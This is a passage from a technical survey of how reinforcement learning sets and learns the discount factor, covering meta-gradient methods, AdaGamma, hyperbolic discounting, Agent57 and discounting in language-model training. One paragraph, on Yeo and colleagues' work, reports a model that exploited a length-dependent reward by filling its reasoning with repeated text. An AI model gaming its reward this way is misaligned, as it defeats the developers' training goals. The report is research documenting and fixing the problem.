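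They add in a footnote that γ′ could look further ahead than the original problem, "perhaps spanning over many episodes", but they did not test this. With such a γ′, the outer loop would favour whichever γ led to more reward in later episodes, even if that γ was itself short-sighted.

Unlike OpenAI Five's network, this network receives its own discount as an input, but it has no action that sets γ. The policy can affect γ only through the experience that the outer loop uses for its tests, and the outer loop does not reward leaving γ unchanged.

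### A critic that keeps γ low

The outer loop tests the agent on short stretches of play, so the result depends heavily on the critic's estimate of later rewards. In the Atari experiments, each stretch was 20 steps long, and the critic estimated the value of everything after it. At γ′ = 0.995, an agent that earns 1 point per step forever has a value of 200, of which the first 20 steps contribute only about 19.

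Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found a flaw at this point. The test needs values at γ′, but existing methods took them from the critic that trains the agent, which learns values at the current γ. After a reward r and a move to state s′, the test should use the first of these expressions, but it used the second:

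r + γ′V_γ′(s′)

r + γ′V_γ(s′)

In the earlier choice between 1 point now and 10 points after 30 steps, if the current γ is 0.9, the critic values the state after the first step of waiting at 10 × 0.9²⁹, or 0.47. Even with γ′ = 1, waiting scores 0.47 in the test and taking the point scores 1. A higher γ would have made waiting more likely, so γ goes down. With the correct values, waiting would score 10 and γ would go up.

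The faulty test favours waiting only if the current γ is above about 0.924, almost the same as the 0.926 at which ordinary training would lead the agent to wait anyway. So although γ′ is 1, the test gives delayed reward little more weight than the γ it is supposed to correct.

Bonnet and colleagues demonstrated the failure in Discounting Chain, a small task in which the first action has delayed effects. They started γ at 0.95, too low for the best policy, and set γ′ to 1. To rule out errors from an undertrained critic, they used exact values for the current γ. In ten runs, the standard method failed to raise γ and settled on the myopic policy. They then calculated separate values for the test at γ′. With these, γ rose and the agent found the best policy.

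In larger tasks, the exact values are unknown, so the test needs a second critic, called the outer critic. This is an extra output on the existing critic network, and it learns values at γ′. Its training doesn't affect the layers it shares with the first critic. The researchers tested it on Snake, a game in which a growing snake has to collect food without hitting itself, with γ starting at 0.8. The agent eventually reached the maximum score with or without the outer critic, but γ rose faster and the agent learned faster with it.

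γ fell because of an estimation bias in the outer loop. Correcting the values used in the test was enough to make γ rise from the same starting point. The agent was not defending its short horizon, since it had no way to block a change to γ.

In actor-critic training, programmers often estimate how much better each action was than expected, then subtract the batch average from each estimate. This does not remove the bias. In the example above, it shifts 0.47 and 1 by the same amount, so taking the point still looks better.

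To make the bias easy to see, the researchers started γ too low, so the size of the bias in ordinary use is less certain. They suggest the correction may help in Atari games with long-delayed rewards, such as Skiing, but did not test this.

### Looking further ahead in training

The outer loop also has a kind of horizon, measured in agent updates instead of steps of play. If it looks only one update ahead, it can miss a change in γ that helps later in training. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) studied longer horizons in *One Step at a Time*. For each adjustment, they simulated several updates, tested the result, and kept only the first update.

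The agents trained on a 12 × 12 version of Snake with a maximum score of 143. The outer loop adjusted γ and three other settings. The table shows the average score over three runs. It also shows the noise in the outer loop's adjustments, as a multiple of the noise with a lookahead of one update.

| Updates ahead | Final score | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
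| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Weighted mix of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |

Looking three updates ahead worked best, and beyond that the added noise outweighed the benefit. To test this explanation, the researchers returned to the signal-and-noise chain and averaged 256 estimates for each adjustment, which removes most of the noise. Looking further ahead then gave better results.

The mix in the last row is a weighted average of the adjustments from looking one, two and three updates ahead. The weights shrink by a constant factor with each extra update ahead, just as γ shrinks the weights of later rewards. The mix scored about the same as looking three updates ahead, with roughly a third of the noise.

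As with Atari, hand-tuning might have achieved part of the gain over fixed settings. Bonnet and colleagues started γ at the standard value of 0.99, and they write that the learning runs showed a higher γ would have done better.

Noise can also bias the adjustments, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) show in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The test result usually isn't a linear function of the agent's parameters, so its average over noisy updates differs from its value after an average update. Their upper bound on this bias halves when each update uses four times as much experience. A second bias arises when standard software differentiates through several updates. The researchers found that correcting for it improved scores on a set of eight Atari games when they learned γ by meta-gradient.

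In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) found a way to look ahead with less computation. Their algorithm runs further updates to obtain a target, then adjusts the settings so that the agent gets closer to the target sooner. It doesn't differentiate through all of those updates. The method set a new Atari record for agents that learn without a model of the game. But it also failed in the Discounting Chain experiment until it had an outer critic, so looking further ahead does not fix a test that uses the wrong values.

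### From a learned discount to a learned objective

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to adjust γ together with the weights of the different parts of the training objective, a correction for outdated experience, and λ. This raised the median score on the 57 Atari games from 243% to 364%. Because so many settings changed at once, the result doesn't show how much γ contributed.

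Their best agent had three policies on top of shared layers, each with its own critic and its own learned discount. Only the first policy controlled the game, and the outer loop evaluated only that policy, with γ′ set to 0.995. The other two served to improve the shared layers, and their discounts settled at different values from the first policy's.

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) goes further and replaces the discounted return altogether with a training target produced by a second neural network. This network takes a stretch of experience, including rewards and the critic's estimates, and outputs the number the agent should learn to predict. After every five updates, the outer loop tests the agent against an ordinary discounted return and uses the result to train the network.

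The researchers call the algorithm FRODO, for "Flexible Reinforcement Objective Discovered Online". They trained it on the 57 games for 16 billion frames each, 80 times as many as in the 2018 experiments. It learned more slowly than IMPALA at first but ended with a clearly higher median score. In eight games they examined more closely, the learned target usually moved far from the return used in the test. The two stayed close throughout training only in Pong.

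No single γ describes what such an agent is training towards, although the test still uses a fixed discount. The researchers also reintroduced ordinary discounting through a mild penalty, which applied when the target for one step differed from the reward plus γ times the target for the next step. For an ordinary return, the two are always equal. Without this penalty, performance dropped significantly and became less stable. A strong penalty also hurt performance, so the best results came from a target that loosely followed the usual structure of a return.

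More recent work learns complete update rules. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *disco rl* that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in future. The original procedure is still used. For example, *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a coefficient in the policy update while training an agent on recorded data.

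### AdaGamma

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of a separate γ for each state. A small network maps each state to a γ between 0.9 and 0.999, which the critic uses in its training target. The method does not differentiate through the agent's updates, but it too needs an independent measure.

Training this network to reduce the critic's own error, r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s), can lower γ without improving any prediction. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110. The target is then 9.9 above or below its average at γ = 0.99, but only 9 at γ = 0.9. Once the critic has adjusted to the new average, its mean squared error falls from 98 to 81 only because the target depends less on the future.

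An experiment on a simulated navigation task confirmed this problem. With a few mild penalties to keep γ in a sensible range, γ averaged 0.911 and was nearly the same in every state (standard deviation 0.0014). Without them, γ went to its minimum of 0.9 in every state.

Held-out data didn't solve the problem. In another version, the critic trained on half of each batch, and the γ network trained on the critic's errors on the other half. The average γ ended at the minimum of 0.9 on all three main tasks. Jiang and colleagues' cross-validation avoided this kind of failure because it scored every candidate γ using the same evaluation discount. Here the error still depended on the γ that the network was adjusting, which probably explains why holding out data made no difference.

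AdaGamma instead compares the critic's one-step target with a return G over several steps, which it calculates with a separate reference discount:

loss = [r + γ(s)V(s′) − G]²

For example, if r = 1, V(s′) = 50 and G = 49, the loss is zero at γ(s) = 0.96 and rises if γ is lowered further. With this loss, γ in the navigation task averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states.

If the critic's values were exactly right for the reference discount, the best γ(s) would equal that discount in every state, leaving aside some details of the algorithm. The differences between states therefore mainly show where the critic's one-step and longer estimates disagree. In AdaGamma this variation compensates for imperfect estimates, whereas Pitis let the discount vary between states to represent an agent's preferences.

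AdaGamma's reference discount is less independent of the learned discounts than γ′ is in the 2018 method. In the main experiments, the reference started at 0.98 and then slowly followed the average of the learned discounts, so the two could drift together.

The researchers combined AdaGamma with PPO and with SAC (soft actor-critic), which also rewards the agent for varying its actions. They ran each setting five times. The table compares SAC's scores on two simulated walking robots.

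| SAC training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ = 0.99 | 5,371 | 3,101 |
| Fixed γ at AdaGamma's average | 5,830 | 3,462 |
| Best fixed γ tested | 6,346 | 3,779 |
| AdaGamma | 6,908 | 4,130 |

A well-chosen fixed γ again provides roughly two thirds of the gain for both robots. On Humanoid, AdaGamma's lead over that fixed γ is large compared with the variation between runs. On Ant, the lead is about 350 points, but the standard deviation across AdaGamma's runs was 1,155, so this is weak evidence that AdaGamma is better. With PPO the gains were smaller, and on Acrobot, AdaGamma did worse than a fixed γ.

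The learned discount also depends on the algorithm. On Ant, AdaGamma's average γ was 0.9733 with SAC and 0.9990 with PPO, which correspond to effective horizons of 37 and 1,000 steps. The robot and its rewards were the same in both cases, so the task alone can't have determined the horizon. On the other tasks used to compare the two algorithms, the averages were close.

Wang and colleagues also tested AdaGamma in a live system at JD Logistics that selects coupons for customers. They divided about a million users evenly between AdaGamma with SAC and standard SAC for four weeks. The reward combined growth in orders with a penalty for expensive coupons. AdaGamma led to more orders per user throughout the test, while coupon spending as a share of sales was almost identical in the two groups. The experiment did not test SAC with a better fixed γ, which had accounted for much of the improvement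 on the simulated robots.

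## One network trained on several discounts

The meta-gradient methods adjust γ during training, but at any time the agent learns from only one γ per state. A network can instead learn values for many discounts at once. Changing the horizon then requires no retraining, only reading a different output or changing an input. The meta-gradient agent's network also received γ as an input, but only to adapt to a single changing discount.

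### Hyperbolic discounting from a mixture of exponentials

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, used such a network to build an agent that discounts hyperbolically, as people and animals tend to do. A reward t steps away then has a weight of 1/(1+kt). The usual Bellman update doesn't work with these weights, because it multiplies by the same γ at every step. Fedus and colleagues got around this with an identity:

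∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt)

For k = 1, the left side is the average of γᵗ over all discounts from 0 to 1. This average is 1 at t = 0, 1/2 at t = 1 and 1/3 at t = 2, which are the hyperbolic weights. Since a return is a weighted sum of rewards, the hyperbolic value of an action is the average of its ordinary values under all these discounts, provided the agent follows the same policy afterwards under every discount. An agent can learn each ordinary value with the usual update.

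In practice the network can learn only a few discounts, so their spacing matters. A plain average over ten evenly spaced discounts (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) gives a reward 9 steps away a weight of 0.096, close to the correct 0.1. For a reward 99 steps away it gives 0.0006 instead of 0.01, because only discounts very near 1 give such a reward much weight. Fedus and colleagues therefore placed more of their discounts near 1.

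Fedus and colleagues justify hyperbolic discounting by uncertainty about risk. A fixed γ corresponds to a known, constant risk that the episode ends. If the risk is unknown and varies between episodes, the episodes that last long are mostly the safe ones, so the chance of surviving one more step rises over time. They use Peter Sozou's 1998 result that if the risk rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving t steps is exactly 1/(1+kt).

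They tested this in Pathworld, where the agent chooses one path. Path i takes i² steps and gives i points at the end, if the agent survives. With k = 0.05, path 4 is worth 4/1.8 = 2.2 points and path 10 is worth 10/6 = 1.7. With a single discount of 0.975, path 4 is still worth more than path 10, but path 10 is worth only 0.8. The mixture estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for every single discount tested.

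Hyperbolic discounting causes a problem when the agent makes more than one choice. In the earlier example, an agent with k = 1 prefers 15 points after eleven steps to 10 points after ten, but if it always measures delays from the current step, it takes the 10 points at step ten. *Decoupling Time and Risk* points out that Fedus and colleagues overlooked this. To stick to its original weights, an agent has to take into account how much time has passed. After ten steps, one more step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 11/12, so the 15 points are worth 13.75 and the agent waits. The same network can produce this behaviour if each output's weight is multiplied by that output's discount at every step, which shifts the mixture towards long horizons. The paper reports that a version with time-dependent behaviour did better than the original, including on Atari games.

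### What improved the Atari scores

For Atari, Fedus and colleagues started from Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN. They used one shared network to process the screen and added a small output layer for each of ten discounts, the largest of which was 0.99. The hyperbolic agent, Hyper-Rainbow, beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three runs per game.

Hyper-Rainbow differs from Rainbow both in how it picks actions and in how many discounts it learns. Multi-Rainbow separates these changes by learning the same ten discounts but always acting on the largest. It did about as well as Hyper-Rainbow, so the improvement came from learning many discounts, not from acting hyperbolically. The extra outputs give the shared layers more to learn from, much like the extra outputs that helped Zhang and colleagues' critics.

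The experiment was a weak test of hyperbolic behaviour, though. In the published settings k is 0.01, so hyperbolic discounting should give a reward 1,000 steps away a weight of 0.09. An average of discounts up to 0.99 can give it at most about 0.00004. Hyper-Rainbow therefore gave very distant rewards no more weight than an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 would.

Across 60 games, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow on 39 and lower on 18. Some differences were very large. In Seaquest it scored about 65,000 compared with Rainbow's 11,800, but in Private Eye it scored 900 compared with Rainbow's 21,600. The lower scores were partly due to prioritised replay, a component of Rainbow that trains more often on experience the network predicted badly. Multi-Rainbow averaged the prediction errors over all ten outputs, and in a test on ten games this component lowered the score in four. Early results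 were better when only the error for the largest discount was used.

### How Agent57 picks a discount

Agent57, from DeepMind, was the first agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. As Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, describe, it learns 32 policies with shared networks. Each policy has its own discount and its own weight β for a novelty bonus, which the agent calculates itself to encourage exploration:

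reward for policy j = game reward + βⱼ × novelty bonus

The discounts range from 0.99 to 0.9999, which correspond to effective horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps. At four frames per step, 10,000 steps is about 11 minutes of play. Policies that give novelty bonuses a high weight β have a low discount γ, because these bonuses arrive at almost every step while game rewards can be rare. Eight of the policies give novelty little or no weight and cover discounts from 0.997 to 0.9999. The networks receive the policy's number as an input, so changing that number changes both the horizon and the weight on novelty.

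A bandit algorithm chooses the policy at the start of each episode. Such algorithms choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each of the 256 copies of the agent that collect experience has its own bandit. Half the time it picks a policy at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of

average score + √(1/N)

The average covers that policy's episodes among the last 160, and N is the number of those episodes. The short window matters because the policies keep improving, so old scores soon become misleading. The score is the undiscounted game score, without novelty bonuses, so policies with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999 are compared on the same measure. For the reported results, a separate bandit with a longer window picks the policy with the best average.

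Badia and colleagues tested the choice of discount separately by adding several discounts and a bandit to R2D2, an earlier agent without novelty bonuses. The capped mean in the table counts any score above the human benchmark as 100%.

| Agent | Games above human benchmark | Capped mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, one discount | 52 | 94.2% | 1,458% |
| R2D2, several discounts and a bandit | 54 | 96.9% | 2,358% |
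| Agent57 | 57 | 100% | 1,933% |

The version of R2D2 in the first row uses the same training loss as the other two agents. With the bandit, R2D2 failed only in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where rewards are very hard to find, so the novelty bonus probably explains Agent57's success there. In the median game, R2D2 with a bandit did better than Agent57. But the result doesn't separate the effect of choosing a discount from the effect of learning several. Learning several had helped Multi-Rainbow, even though it always acted on the same one. Testing a version that learned all the discounts but acted on only one would have separated the two effects.

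The game Skiing shows why choosing between discounts is useful. The player must ski through gates as fast as possible, and penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end. R2D2 scored −4,596 with γ fixed at 0.9999, close to the human benchmark of −4,337, and −3,851 with the bandit. But Badia and colleagues found that fixing γ at 0.9999 made training very unstable across the full set of games. In Solaris, for example, R2D2 scored about 15,000 with this discount and 52,500 with the usual one. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of γ, because the version with the usual discount may also have learned from longer stretches of play, which alone raised Agent57's score in Solaris from 17,000 to 44,000.

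The bandit's choices differed between games and changed during training. In Skiing it soon settled on a high discount, and in Hero it generally chose a low one. In Gravitar, Beam Rider and two other games it began with low discounts and moved to higher ones, much like the schedules other researchers set by hand. Because each low γ comes with a high β, this shift could reflect a declining need for exploration as much as a need for a longer horizon. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, likewise describes the bandit as adjusting the discount and balancing exploration against exploitation.

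### Several timescales for reaching goals

No single horizon works well for both near and distant goals. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from recorded data to reach any given goal. The agents receive a reward of −1 per step until they arrive. At γ = 0.99, the value of a state approaches −100 as the goal gets farther away, so all distant states have almost the same value.

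One remedy is to treat every k steps as a single step when discounting. The table shows how much the value rises under this method when an agent moves 25 steps closer to its goal, at γ = 0.99.

| Distance to goal | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 17.3 | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The network's errors would hide a difference of 0.001. The best k is proportional to the distance, about a hundredth of it at this γ. Dutenhefner and colleagues therefore give the value network k as an input and train it on many values of k, a method they call GITA.

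The policy learns by imitating recorded behaviour, with more weight on moves that raised the value. GITA calculates this weight for k = 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 and takes the average. The weight grows exponentially with the rise in value, so the k with the largest rise counts most. GITA's average success rate over 23 tasks was 7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, which uses a single k tuned for each task. Without k as an input, success in one maze fell from 82% to 40%.

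The researchers still had to tune γ for each task. These are the success rates in the largest maze for three simulated bodies, all trained on short recordings that the agent has to combine.

| Body | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Four-legged robot | 42% | 17% | 0% |
| Humanoid | 10% | 61% | 68% |

The best γ differs for each body, although the maze is the same. Discounting may not be the only reason, because γ also sets the average k in training, which is 50, 100 and 200 for the three columns. The recordings for the point and the four-legged robot are 200 steps long, so at γ = 0.995 many of the longer jumps run past the end of a recording and have to be cut short.

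GITA's value network can estimate values for any k after training, but its policy doesn't take k as an input. Its mixture of horizons is therefore fixed once training ends, unlike Agent57's.

### The selector determines the horizon

A network with several discounts can rank the same two actions in opposite ways. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026), going left earns 10 points at once and going right earns 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Outputs trained at 0.1 and 0.9 would rank left higher, and one trained at 0.5 would rank right higher. Each output can be correct for its own discount, so what the agent does also depends on the selector, the part of the system that picks an output or mixes them.

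Samiei and colleagues use a small network as the selector, which sets the mixture for each state and learns from the prediction error of the mixed values at γ = 1. They trained agents on three grid tasks in turn. The best effective horizons were 16 to 32 steps for the first task, 32 to 512 for the second and 128 for the third. Scores were close to those of the best single discounts, but in five runs the selector gave the most weight to poorly performing discounts on the last task. The agents in those runs still reached the main reward, even when an agent trained on the most heavily weighted discount alone did not. So that discount doesn't reliably show how far ahead such an agent can act.

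*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) isolates the effect of the selector. The agent learns values for five discounts from 0.7 to 0.99 and gives more weight to longer horizons when one action looks clearly best. Each output keeps its ordinary update, and the weighting affects only which action the agent takes.

On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, this agent averaged 204 steps per episode over training. With equal weights for all five outputs, it averaged 217, about the same as ordinary Q-learning with the best single discount. The outputs in this version shared no trainable layers, so learning several discounts couldn't improve a common representation as it did in Multi-Rainbow. The gain came from the actions the selector chose and the experience they produced. The agent had the best average on only two of eight benchmarks.

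Albelaihi and Altahhan also tried a selector that measured confidence by how closely the five outputs agreed. Performance was almost the same, at 205 steps. But the average discount in the mixture fell slightly during training, from 0.795 to 0.784, whereas with the original selector it had risen from 0.782 to 0.816. The task, the five discounts and the update rule were the same for both selectors, so the rule for mixing the outputs determined whether the average rose or fell.

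## Discounting tokens and turns in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models usually sets γ to exactly 1, whereas game-playing agents almost always train with γ below 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that nearly all training frameworks use a value of 1 and that researchers have rarely tried others.

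A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. For a maths problem, a program typically compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, with no reward for earlier tokens.

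Since every episode ends, the return is finite without discounting. With γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer. Developers measure the same quantity when they test the model, so the mismatch between training return and test score seen in Atari agents doesn't arise.

### A price on length

With γ below 1, a correct answer that takes T tokens has a return of γᵀ⁻¹ at the start of the response. The table shows this value for three lengths.

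| γ per token | 200 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

In most of the earlier examples, γ determined whether a small reward now was worth more than a larger one later. Here there is only one reward, of fixed size, so γ can only make it worth more the sooner it arrives. γ therefore penalises length, much as it would for the robot that had to escape from a maze.

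Discounting lowers the reward for longer answers only when they are correct. A wrong answer earns 0 whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000, so discounting by itself does not reward the model for stopping a hopeless attempt early. If developers score wrong answers as −1 instead of 0, discounting favours long wrong answers over short ones, because the delay shrinks the penalty.

Developers who want shorter responses usually leave γ at 1 and change the reward. Yang and colleagues describe several such methods. ThinkPrune gives no reward to responses above a cutoff and tightens the cutoff over successive rounds of training. DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows as a response runs further past a threshold. LEASH raises its penalty while responses exceed a target length and lowers it once they are shorter. Unlike these methods, discounting doesn't need a target length, though developers still have to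 choose γ.

### Accuracy first, then length

A low enough γ will obviously make a model prefer quick guesses to careful answers. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this doesn't happen. Let p be the probability that a model answers correctly, and let L be the average length of its correct responses. For γ close to 1,

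expected return ≈ p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

The first part is accuracy, and the second is a small penalty for each token. For example, a developer might compare three models whose correct responses always have the same length.

| Accuracy | Length | Return at γ = 0.9999 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 401 tokens | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| 90% | 201 tokens | 0.882 | 0.737 |
| 85% | 101 tokens | 0.842 | 0.769 |

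At γ = 0.9999, the best model is the shorter of the two accurate ones. At γ = 0.999, the third model is best, even though it is less accurate.

As γ approaches 1, the penalty for length shrinks towards zero, while differences in accuracy stay the same size. A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, must therefore have the highest accuracy available. Policies with equal accuracy differ only in their length penalty, so the Blackwell-optimal policy also has the shortest correct responses among the most accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that a model can shorten its responses up to a point without losing any accuracy.

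The proof that such a policy exists adapts the proof for ordinary MDPs, which requires a finite number of policies. A trained language model has infinitely many parameter settings, but if it always outputs its most likely token, it has only finitely many possible behaviours.

The theory gives little guidance on which γ to use. Ayoub and colleagues derive a general limit on how close to 1 the threshold can be, but even for a toy problem with ten states, deterministic transitions and a fixed start, their formula guarantees only that the threshold is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ below 1. The approximation above is also guaranteed to be accurate only when γ is very close to 1. If responses can have at most H tokens, its error is at most (H−1)(H−2)/2 × (1−γ)². With a limit of 2,048 tokens, that guarantees an error below one percentage point only if γ is above about 0.99993.

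Near-ties in accuracy are a further problem because they push the threshold for γ very close to 1. If one policy is right 80.1% of the time in 600 tokens and another is right 80% of the time in 300, the more accurate one is preferred only when γ is above 0.999996. Few developers would want to use twice as many tokens to gain a tenth of a percentage point. A useful γ will often be below the theoretical threshold, so developers have to judge whether the lost accuracy is too small to matter.

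### Shorter reasoning at about the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues tested discounting with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that needs no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, makes those with above-average rewards more likely, and makes the others less likely. All tokens in a response get the same credit. The researchers used the reward

γᴷ × correctness + formatting

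where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning before its final answer.

Suppose a group contains a correct response with 100 reasoning tokens, a correct one with 300, and two wrong ones. At γ = 0.999, the correctness rewards are 0.90, 0.74, 0 and 0, which average 0.41. Both correct responses become more likely, especially the shorter one. If all the responses in a group are correct, the longer ones receive below-average rewards and become less likely. With γ = 1, such a group would provide no training signal about correctness or length.

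The formatting reward encourages the model to tag its reasoning and answer so that the checking program can find them. The researchers left this reward undiscounted and excluded the tags and the final answer from K. When they discounted the entire response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model then sometimes left out necessary tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

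Discounting can also make training collapse. If the model changes too fast, it learns to stop early and loses the ability to reason through a problem. To prevent this, the researchers penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, and they updated that copy at regular intervals. They also sampled more responses for the discounted models where necessary, because shorter responses provide less training data per prompt.

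They chose the lowest γ that kept training accuracy as high as it was without a discount. The results in the table are for models they selected this way. Qwen, Llama and Phi are open-weight language models, and 7B means seven billion parameters.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
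| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328.4 | 257.7 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134.3 | 716.3 |
| OLYMPIAD | Phi-4 | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,059.9 | 707.6 |

On GSM8K and MATH, responses became 13% to 22% shorter and accuracy hardly changed, averaged over three training runs with ten evaluations each. The selection rule makes similar accuracy likely, but the researchers applied it to training accuracy, and these results come from separate test problems. Phi-4's responses shortened more, by 33% to 43% on the four tests used for that model.

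The ten-point gain on AMC 2023 is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 14B gained almost as much on the same test, and both of these larger models also became more accurate on most of the other tests. But competition tests like this one are small, and both models lost some accuracy on OLYMPIAD. Ayoub and colleagues leave open whether shorter reasoning generalises better.

They then varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened its responses, but too low a value also reduced accuracy, as the three-model example suggests.

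Ayoub and colleagues describe a small fixed penalty per token as equivalent to discounting in this setting. Under both, accuracy takes priority if the penalty for length is small enough. However, only the fixed penalty also shortens wrong answers.

### A separate discount for each reward

In the experiments above, a long response lowers the credit for all its tokens equally. If the algorithm instead calculates a separate return for every token, tokens near the end get almost the full reward and tokens near the beginning get much less. A reasoning step 500 tokens before the end gets 0.7% of the reward at γ = 0.99 and 61% at γ = 0.999.

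Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) discounted in this way when they trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B with PPO in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. The model had first learned to imitate long written reasoning in which a stronger model tried several approaches and corrected its mistakes.

Their correctness reward already depended on length. Short correct answers earned slightly more than long ones, and short wrong answers lost more than long wrong ones, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it was unlikely to be right. With enough training, the model exploited this by filling its reasoning on hard questions with repeated text, so the researchers added a penalty on each repeated token.

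They expected the two rewards to need different discounts. A repetition is a local mistake, so a low γ directs the penalty at the tokens that caused it. A correct answer can depend on a step that the model took thousands of tokens earlier. They changed PPO so that each reward had its own γ:

credit for token t = Σₗ (γ_cˡ × correctness reward at t+l + γ_rˡ × repetition penalty at t+l) − V(sₜ)

Here γ_c is the discount for correctness, γ_r is the discount for repetition, and V is the critic's estimate. The table gives percentage accuracy on four tests. MATH-500 and AIME contain competition maths, TheoremQA covers science and engineering, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

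| γ_c | γ_r | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

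Leaving correctness undiscounted and discounting repetition mildly gave the best results on three of the four tests. The discount on correctness mattered far more than the one on repetition. With both discount factors at 0.99, the model did worse on every test after reinforcement learning than before it.

Lowering γ_c also changed how the model reasoned. It wrote "alternatively" more often and quickly gave up approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. In a sample at γ_c = 0.99, the model works on the equation p(p(x)) = x for a quadratic p. It proposes one approach, drops it, decides to look for the roots of p(p(x)) − x, then says this seems complicated and there may be a better way.

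Yeo and colleagues suggest that the low γ undervalues stepping stones, because fairly few tokens before the answer get much of the reward. They compare the behaviour to failures of delayed gratification. This explanation fits the arithmetic, but they didn't test it separately. The frequency of one word is also a rough measure of how often a model changes its approach.

The result doesn't conflict with the shorter responses that Ayoub and colleagues obtained. Their discount favored shorter responses, but GRPO still gave the early reasoning in a correct response as much credit as the last step. The response lengths also differed greatly. Yeo and colleagues allowed up to about 14,000 tokens, and over that length even γ = 0.999 leaves less than a millionth of the reward at the start.

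### Discounting once per turn

Language models increasingly work as agents that take many turns to complete a task. In each turn the model writes some text, calls a tool such as a search engine or a program, and reads the result. Developers can discount once per turn instead of once per token. If a turn has 500 tokens, a γ of 0.95 per turn corresponds to about 0.9999 per token, which is much milder than the 0.999 that harmed Yeo and colleagues' model.

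The choice depends on what counts as an action. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of training environments for language-model agents, points out that many developers apply GRPO to a whole interaction as if it were a single action. All turns then get the same credit, which effectively fixes γ at 1. This removes the incentive to finish quickly unless the reward itself shrinks with length, as it did when Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO.

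Liu and colleagues instead treat each response as an action. They calculate the discounted return from each turn onward, subtract the batch average, and divide by the standard deviation.

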